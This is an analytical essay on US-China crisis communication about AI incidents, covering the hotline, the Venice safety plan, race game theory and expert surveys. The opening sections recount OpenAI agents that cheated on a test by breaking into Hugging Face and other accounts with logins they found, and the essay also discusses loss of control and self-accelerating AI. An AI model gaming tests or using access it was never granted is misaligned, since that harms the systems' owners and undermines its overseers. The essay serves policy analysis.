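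OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. Another alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

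In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the later technical report concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all work on the main model involved. It concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat on the test and that nobody had intended the attack.

### If the target had been a Chinese hospital

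Suppose the agents had wanted a medical data file from a hospital in Chengdu and had overloaded its records system, as they had OpenAI's service. An agent had already searched for protein data in May, so such a target is plausible.

The hospital's staff would have known first, when they lost access to patients' records and found signs of a break-in during the weekend of 11 July. Some of the traffic would have come from unrelated companies, because the agents used other people's accounts and servers as relays. By 16 July a very good Chinese investigation might have established, as Hugging Face did, that the intruder was an AI agent. But the investigators could not have known from this whether a person had told the agent to attack a hospital.

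OpenAI would have known even less. It had stopped one break-in on its own network and thought it had fixed the problem. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation on 14 July, American officials could have checked with their military and intelligence agencies and denied responsibility in good faith. When OpenAI found the hospital's login details six days later, Washington would have had to withdraw its denial. Many Chinese officials would then have suspected that the denial had been a lie and that the accident during a test was an excuse made up to replace it.

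The real investigation was also easier than this one would have been, because OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business with each other and their engineers could compare evidence on the day they realised it might match. OpenAI had no such relationship with a Chinese hospital. Its lawyers might have hesitated to tell one that an unreleased American model had broken in, and the hospital might have suspected that the call was a trick.

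There was also no obvious channel to use. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, but it had not yet begun. Beijing could have gone through the American embassy, and the two militaries had a telephone line, but neither was meant for an AI company reporting a problem it had discovered.

A working channel would have helped most if Chinese officials had used it to ask a question. If their investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, as Hugging Face's did, they could have passed it to Washington, and American officials could have asked OpenAI to search its records. They might have had an answer several days sooner. If the channel had carried only announcements from the country responsible, China would have received nothing through it until 20 July.

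One hospital's failure would more likely have led to protests, sanctions or a retaliatory hack than to war. The danger would have been greater during a military confrontation over Taiwan, when a government might see the loss of a hospital as the first stage of a larger attack. Relations between the countries matter at least as much as the damage. Australia found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA notes, but as an American ally it had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

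### What the governments have agreed

The idea of an emergency line dates to Biden and Xi's 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about creating one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Geneva talks followed, but Asia Society notes that the channel set up there did not continue under the next American administration.

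Bessent revived the proposal in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, before Xi's state visit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reported that Bessent mentioned the dangers of AI agents behaving uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by non-state actors.

Each government then published one sentence about the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House said the countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used the same phrase but with "AI" instead of "SI".

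China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it did not adopt the term "super intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as the term means all AI. If a future administration used it only for the most advanced systems, the two governments could disagree about whether to use the hotline for a faulty program in a power station.

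Neither sentence defines an incident, names the agency that will answer, or sets a deadline for a reply. Berkowitz pointed out that it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

The choice of institution may matter more than the wording. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the agreement on AI came out of the trade talks and that He Lifeng and Bessent set up the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Both men have direct access to their presidents, which is useful in an emergency. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks. In November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American technology restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

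The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent disabled a military satellite, the incident would seem to fall under both the AI channel and the military one. Unless officials decide beforehand which to use, each side may wait for a call on a different one.

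Little more about the channel had become public by early December. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue aimed partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV, but neither government has announced that the channel is working.

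### When one government should alert the other

Three experts whom VOA interviewed described different uses for the channel. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would quickly involve both countries' leaders if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

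Their approaches give different results when applied to particular cases:

| Case | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other notes inside an American laboratory | No alert | No alert | Research accident |
| Agents copy a Chinese company's code but damage nothing | Alert | Probably no alert | Research accident |
| Agents accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital | Alert | Alert | Research accident; perhaps a matter for leaders |
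| Criminals use an agent to shut down the hospital | Alert | Alert | Deliberate attack; perhaps a matter for leaders |
| AI in an early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist | No alert | No alert yet | A matter for leaders |

Triolo's trigger gives the earliest warning of a break-in, since an intruder usually gets in before anything fails. But it could also produce many calls, because agents browse the web constantly and some will use a password they find there. OpenAI's review found several more accounts that its models had entered without permission. Officials who received such alerts every week might miss a serious one.

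Chan's threshold would reserve the line for real emergencies, but the first call would come after the harm, when the injured government might already be deciding how to respond. The Hugging Face break-in also would not have met the threshold if the victim had been a similar Chinese company, because nothing important stopped working.

Sisson's division would help investigators decide what to do once they know the cause. It is less useful for the first call, whose main purpose is to find out whether the incident was an accident or an attack. The first message would have to describe the incident without saying which it was: "One of our hospitals is offline, an AI agent seems responsible, and these are the servers it used."

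Xiao proposes that the two governments communicate about a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly discovered flaws. That would cover the notes inside the laboratory, which the other two might miss. A sensible arrangement could set a low threshold for contact between technical staff and a much higher one for leaders, similar to Liu Chong's graded response levels. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a more formal crisis mechanism.

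### Why the line might fail

China may not answer a call during a crisis. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian research craft that the wind had blown off course. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in ChinaTalk that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for such crises, but the Chinese army did not connect the call. Kimmel also notes that China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

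The balloon dispute is an uncomfortably close precedent, because it was also about whether an intrusion was accidental. An AI line might work better for two reasons. In the hospital case, China would be the victim and would want information, while Washington would want to explain. Technical staff might also find it easier to answer than a defence minister, whose every call has political meaning. But neither reason helps much if a Chinese agent damages an American hospital and Beijing fears that answering will look like a confession. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking". Regular test calls and small technical exchanges could at least make answering less of a political decision.

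Governments may also have nothing useful to say, because private companies hold the facts. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities understand the models, while governments manage crises. Even Hugging Face's customers depended on what the companies chose to publish. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's brief update.

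Triolo argues that both countries must first require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. He would also give the channel dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. These measures would have sped up the message on 20 July, but companies can report only the incidents they recognise. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing an internal service and decided the test could continue. A reporting rule would have helped then only if it had covered warning signs inside a laboratory, and companies would probably resist such a rule.

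A truthful report can also reveal weaknesses. If Washington had told Beijing everything about the July incident, it would have disclosed the hacking ability of an unreleased American model, the failures in OpenAI's security and perhaps software flaws that other companies had not yet fixed. Triolo says the line could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

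In the first hours, an American official could say that an American company's agents caused the break-in and that the company has stopped them, and could list the addresses the hospital should block. The message would not need to include the model's weights or the details of how the agents broke in.

But a government that had deliberately attacked a hospital could also send a short message blaming a runaway agent. The Hugging Face investigation suggests a partial remedy, since the companies connected their cases by comparing login details and a server name, without opening all their records to each other. Such a comparison can show whose computers the attack came from, but not what the people who ran them intended. To judge intent, Chinese investigators would want to see the agents' instructions and a record of what they did, which OpenAI and Washington would be much more reluctant to provide.

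### The more ambitious plan from Venice

IDAIS had proposed far more than a telephone line two years earlier. At its third meeting, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, participants discussed how to enforce the red lines that the scientists had agreed on in Beijing. They included Bengio, Yao, Hinton and governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), former heads of state joined the later sessions.

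The first of three parts in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers emergency preparedness. Each country would create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. These authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a prearranged response. Countries that did not comply could lose access to markets.

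The 2026 channel covers only a small part of the Venice plan, because the two countries have agreed only to talk about incidents. Under the Venice plan, the hospital in Chengdu would have had a Chinese authority to call, and that authority would have known its American counterpart. The American authority might also have had a register of the models capable of such an attack, so it could have quickly questioned a few companies before denying anything.

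The second part, a safety assurance framework, is meant to prevent the accident. Developers would test every model. If a model crossed an early-warning threshold, they would need a "safety case", a detailed argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Independent auditors would check the developers' claims. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down if it began operating outside its intended environment.

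The main model in the Hugging Face incident shows a gap in this framework. The scientists' basic requirement was a safety case before deployment, but OpenAI never meant to release the model. The scientists also said that states could demand expert approval before further training, as an option for the most capable models. Only that approval requirement, or an automatic shutdown that worked inside the laboratory, would clearly have applied in July 2026.

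The third part is research on verification, meaning ways to check a developer's or another country's claims about AI safety. The scientists wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for it through global funds. The version published in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets an eventual target of a third of spending on AI research and development, while the text in the AGORA database specifies only "a significant fraction". Possible methods include independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

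This research could help distinguish real accidents from false excuses. If OpenAI could prove to Chinese investigators what instructions its agents had received, without showing them the model, Washington's claim of an accident would be far more believable. Such methods would take years to develop and test, and they would probably not cover a secret military system.

The scientists also asked states to keep cooperation on AI safety separate from their wider competition over the technology. The governments have instead put the dialogue under their trade negotiators, who also handle the dispute over chips.

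## Whether the race itself is the danger

Many Chinese participants in the dialogues argue that rivalry between the two countries is itself a cause of catastrophe, and some Americans agree. A race makes harms that AI could cause anyway more likely, because developers have less time to test their models and governments have less reason to admit accidents. Many American officials and executives think losing the race is more dangerous than the race itself, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else.

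### Two Chinese criticisms

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) that each country looks for security in a technological lead, but without shared guardrails, the harder both try, the less secure both may become. She reasons that AI's abilities advance faster than anyone can write rules for them, and that many risks appear only after people use a system widely and across borders. A country that hurries to deploy a model therefore can't know what risks it is taking.

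Scholars of international relations call a similar problem the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. One way AI makes this worse is that a badly tested AI agent can also harm the country that built it, whereas a warship mainly threatens the enemy.

Cai objects to competition without guardrails such as incident reports, crisis communication and limits on high-risk uses. She does not want to end the competition itself, and says the two countries cannot return to a world without it. This makes her claim easier to defend but more modest, since a government could accept all of those guardrails and go on racing as fast as before.

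According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS argues that describing AI development as a "race" hides how interconnected it is, gives developers incentives that conflict with safety, and increases mistrust. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, she adds that if each government treats every advance by the other as its own loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when it is most needed.

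Xiao attributes the language of winning mainly to Washington, but Chinese companies compete hard too. She notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to talk publicly about AGI. Calling the competition a race can also be both harmful and accurate. If the other country really is racing, a government gains little protection by avoiding the word.

The evidence that racing weakens safety is stronger for companies than for countries. Some leading American developers weakened their pledges to pause because their competitors might not pause, and their closest competitors are mostly one another. There is also no public sign that fear of China had hurried OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. An agreement between governments would not stop this commercial race unless it also bound the companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the proposed alert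 system would do little to reduce competition because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

### The American case for a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposite argument in September 2026, in an essay that also called for slower AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

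The first reason is weaker, because the worst known loss of control happened at an American company. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second depends on how much military power a lead in AI would bring. Bauschard, an American who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more of the robots, factories and engineers needed to make drones.

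Others value the lead because it leaves time for safety work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends extending it so that the United States can manage the risks and negotiate from a stronger position. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra tests and still be in front, while one that is two weeks ahead can't. This is close to the reverse of Cai's paradox, since here the advantage makes caution possible. The extra time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and President Trump has shown little wish to do so. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

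A large American lead could also frighten China into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation, since outsiders cannot see what Chinese leaders privately think. But the larger the lead Americans need to feel safe, the more reason China has to prevent it.

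Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief behind both fears, that the winner gains a permanent strategic advantage. Its author, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, accepts that the competition is real. But he thinks that developing AI as fast as possible in the U.S. while denying China as much technology as possible could turn out far worse than the threat this strategy is meant to address.

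### The race as a game

An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose each country can either race to develop AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, which stand for its wealth and security. If both race, each gets 1 because of the cost and tension. If only one races, it gets 4 because it takes the lead, and the other gets 0.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. A country that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise of restraint is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

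The first version leaves out accidents that hurt both countries no matter which one causes them, such as an AI agent that spreads through hospital computers around the world. Suppose the risk of such accidents lowers each country's score by 2 points if one country races and by 2.5 if both do.

| Choices | Points without shared accidents | Points with shared accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
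| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2, other −2 |
| Both race | 1 each | −1.5 each |

A country now does best to restrain itself if it expects the other to do so, since its payoff is 3 rather than the 2 it would get by racing. If it expects the other to race, it still does best to race, for a payoff of −1.5 rather than −2, because it will suffer from the accidents anyway and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

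A country scores higher on average by showing restraint than by racing if the probability *p* that the other side also shows restraint is above one third. Restraint brings an average of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points and racing brings 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is one third.

That is a low threshold, but it rises quickly if falling behind is worse. If an American president thinks that China would use a lead to dominate the United States, and rates being left behind at −5 instead of 0 before accidents, restraint is the better choice only when the probability is above about 85%. People who doubt the accidents would instead change the loss that a lone racer causes. If that loss is less than 1 point, racing is always better, as in the first version. If the second racer added more than 1 point to the loss, restraint would be better even against a rival that raced. Cai and Amodei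 could agree on all the reasoning and still disagree about policy because they put different values on an accident and on being behind.

The example also helps explain why agreement about the risks has led to so little cooperation. According to an essay on China-US Focus, the issue is whether each country trusts the other to show restraint, not whether it understands the dangers. Each side first asks whether a cooperative proposal would benefit the other.

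The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which experts thought Chinese policy concentrated on spreading existing AI through the economy, while Chinese companies talked about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones do. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, Sixth Tone found many Chinese companies more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models. An American could take this focus on cost as restraint, but it could equally result from the chip shortage, in which case it might end once China has enough chips.

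Real governments have more options than the two in the example. They can slow down a little, watch what the other side does, and then decide again. This makes trust easier to build if each side can see the other's actions. Governments also don't fully control the companies in the race.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The stakes are higher if AI can do much of the work of building better AI, which can then do still more of it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this is starting to happen across the industry and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarise a report by a United Nations scientific panel, which found that the length or difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable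 methods of control lagged behind.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build and one country starts six months before the other. If every generation takes the same time, the leader stays half a generation ahead. Now suppose each generation halves the time needed for the next, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The leader finishes its fourth generation after 22.5 months. By then the follower has finished only one, so the same six-month delay has left it three generations behind.

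In the same example, two months of safety testing fit easily into a year of development, but by the fourth generation the developer could have a new model before it had finished testing the last one. Waiting for the results would then use up much of its lead.

The halving could not continue for long, because it would produce infinitely many generations by the end of the second year. Experiments take time and computing power even when AI designs them. Fist and colleagues think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be.

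Self-acceleration makes accidents worse, which is a reason for restraint, but it also makes a lead more valuable. If the prize for racing alone rose from 4 points to 6, the shared loss would have to exceed 3 points before restraint was again the best response to the other side's restraint.

Chinese experts know this scenario well. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, then warned at that year's Shanghai conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control.

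### Calls for cooperation and for a slowdown

On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion of existential risk on Capitol Hill. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) names the speakers as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. They agreed that uncontrollable AI was plausible, that current assessments might underestimate the risk, and that AI governance should transcend geopolitical rivalry. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk-monitoring systems.

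Xue directs the institute that published this account, and Sanders had brought together people who were already worried, so their agreement is unsurprising. The speakers also compared governing AI to Cold War nuclear arms control, an analogy that American sceptics reject. NIPP (2026), a Washington defence think tank, argues that inspectors can count and limit weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by speeding up while everyone else slows down. The objection that AI can't be counted like weapons is strong for software, which is easy to copy, but weaker for chip factories and data centres.

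Three months later, Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at WAIC, which ran from 17 to 20 July. According to Concordia, Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Amandeep Singh Gill discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. WAIC was also part of the competition. DigiChina's *Forum* describes it as a crucial venue for Beijing to promote an alternative model of AI development amid rising tension. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the day before WAIC opened.

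Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a country, or in the world, may build AI above a specified level of ability. Unlike a general halt, this would let work below that level continue. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

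Amodei's essay followed on 12 September with a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

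Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But he says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, and Lawfare put Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models. If so, slowing down without China's cooperation would gain at most about half of the one-year minimum he wants. Gaining the full year would take either a longer lead or China's cooperation, and he calls for both in his essay.

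Chinese critics focused on Amodei's pairing of cooperation with competition. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's copy of a Global Times article, quotes his hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow its development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's essay as White House policy. Xiao replied that Anthropic has a financial interest because it competes with Chinese open models.

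Chinese state media also used safety to argue against the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown. A Global Times editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, said that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control in global AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

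Beijing therefore rejected a slowdown that came with tighter restrictions on China. We cannot tell from this how it would respond to an equal slowdown, which the American government has not offered. But in the replies these newspapers quoted, no Chinese official offered to slow Chinese development in return for anything, so the replies do not rebut NIPP's suspicion.

Washington also rejected the idea of slowing AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown in their September dialogue, but neither seemed likely to raise it.

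In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He now wants American law to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic itself is racing to superintelligence and so induces others to race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but also accelerates the field.

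A slowdown across borders would also need inspections, and Cai's position is a serious obstacle to them. Amodei relies on evaluators who work inside companies and examine how the companies train their models. Cai says China could accept common test formats and exchanges about methods, but safety evaluation must not become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of weights, training data or core engineering. If Beijing agrees with her, the two countries would have to verify a slowdown without seeing most of what Amodei wants evaluators to see.

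### Export controls and "chips for safety"

The dispute over export controls diverted the Geneva talks in 2024, and it has since become harder to separate from safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed to build frontier models.

China's best argument is that Washington asks for trust while trying to keep China weaker. In May 2025, American guidance warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. Washington said the chips might have been produced in violation of its export rules. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, translates the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that the United States was abusing export controls to "contain and suppress" China.

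Some Chinese experts also question America's standing to lead on safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that they think the United States should first strengthen its rules at home, since it lacks even a basic federal framework for AI. Export controls on chips may also directly hinder safety work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese developers lack advanced chips for safety evaluation, as well as for training and running models.

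The American argument is that chips are the part of AI a government can most easily withhold. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says export controls have defended the democracies' lead. If AI takes over AI research, chips will matter even more, because a country with more of them can run more artificial researchers. In April 2026, Dmitry Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator told a congressional committee that the ban on selling advanced chips to China needed to be rigorously enforced so as not to "arm the enemy" (Rosen 2026, *Our AI Race with China*).

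Under a proposed deal called "chips for safety," the United States would ease its export controls on chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, says that Washington rejected the idea in 2024 and should do so again. There are good reasons to refuse, since China could use the chips for weapons research as easily as for safety tests, and the United States could not take them back if China broke its promise. The deal would also reward Beijing for withholding measures that it needs for its own protection. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a related American suspicion that Beijing will use safety talks as cover for its objections to export controls.

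Controls could, in theory, make restraint easier. In the game with shared accidents, if controls took more than half a point from China whenever it raced, China would do better to restrain even while the United States raced. Knowing this, the United States would do best to restrain as well, since it would get 3 points from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone. Amodei hopes for something like this result. But it depends on America not wanting the lead too much. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, and racing alone is worth 6 points, the United States would keep racing while China held back, which is what Beijing fears.

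Controls may also lose their effect. Zhang (2026) examines American technology restrictions and Chinese control of rare earths, and argues that each coercive step gives the other side a stronger reason to reduce its dependence. If China had its own supply of advanced chips, it would be harder to slow down and would have less to gain from a bargain.

Neither Singer nor Xiao thinks the governments must settle this dispute before they discuss safety. Singer considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable, and Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". Both propose exchanges on how to test models, but Singer would keep the chip controls in place, while Xiao wants no new restrictions just before a meeting.

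## How experts rank the threats, and what their agreement shows

Most experts who want official talks on AI have their own list of topics. Jay Kimmel, the former American diplomat who warned about unanswered hotlines, tried to find out which topics people with experience of such talks would put first.

### Kimmel's survey

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked in track two dialogues or on AI safety. Kimmel took some topics from the document comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the dialogue announced in May.

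Everyone scored each topic twice, from 1 to 5. The feasibility score was for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks can fail. The value score was for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Four topics did best on the two scores combined:

- the help AI models could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
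- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk, which the two governments had discussed in 2024

The first three overlap a good deal, since a terrorist who used an AI model to make a pathogen would fall under all three. Kimmel thinks they ranked high because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, which were nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The ratings used a five-point scale, so "above 50%" presumably means an average score above 3, which is a rougher judgement than a percentage would normally be. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics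 more urgent.

The former officials have reason to be pessimistic because they have watched China suspend dialogues over unrelated disputes. Track-two participants tend to be more optimistic, since people who think talking to China is hopeless rarely spend years doing it. Neither group could check its estimates against official talks about current models, because no official talks had taken place since Geneva.

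The software topic is a surprising choice for the more sceptical group. Kimmel says it might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation, and Washington has not wanted Chinese institutions to use models like Mythos. A weaker form of cooperation might work, in which each country uses its own models to search the same public code for flaws and publishes the fixes.

The survey is very small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. If one of the seven former officials had given a topic 5 instead of 2, its average would have risen by 0.43, which could easily have moved it across the middle of the scale. There was no separate Chinese panel. The scores also don't measure how dangerous the threats are, because a topic can score high because it is easy to discuss. Loss of control is not among the top four topics, but the participants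 may have considered it serious and doubted that governments could make progress on it.

### What Chinese experts might have answered

Nobody appears to have published a similar survey of Chinese experts. The closest is a survey of students by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. They questioned 510 people at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

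According to *Survey*, 60.7% of the students believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about a quarter thought it would be safe whatever the two countries did. They worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk. Some of them may later advise the government or build AI models, but they were not experts, and they answered two years before Mythos.

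The table below makes another rough comparison, between Chinese experts' views, Kimmel's results and Scott Bessent's account of what the official talks might cover, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese views come from AI Safety in China's summary of articles that Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Cai Cuihong and the think tank CICIR published around Trump's visit in May 2026.

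| Threat | One of Kimmel's four leading topics? | Named by Bessent? | Chinese experts who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons or risks | Yes | Yes | Xiao, CICIR |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Yes | Yes | Xiao, Sun |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Sun, Cai, CICIR |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Sun, Cai, CICIR |
| Cyberattacks | Not separately | Yes | Xiao, Cai |

Loss of control is more prominent in the Chinese articles than in Kimmel's results, and biology is less so. CICIR mentions biology only as one of the fields in which a loss of control could cause trouble. But a newsletter chose these four articles, and their writers weren't asked to score the threats. Cai also attached a condition that a survey like Kimmel's would not capture. She said China would exchange information with the United States as an equal, but would not accept "being folded passively into" rules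 that Washington had written alone.

### Who takes part, and who decides

Joint statements make agreement look wider than any of these comparisons do, partly because of who signs them. If organisers invite 20 scientists who already fear losing control of AI, they will probably get 20 signatures, whether such scientists make up 5% of the profession or 60%. IDAIS has this problem because its conveners were worried before they met and invited people who took the danger seriously.

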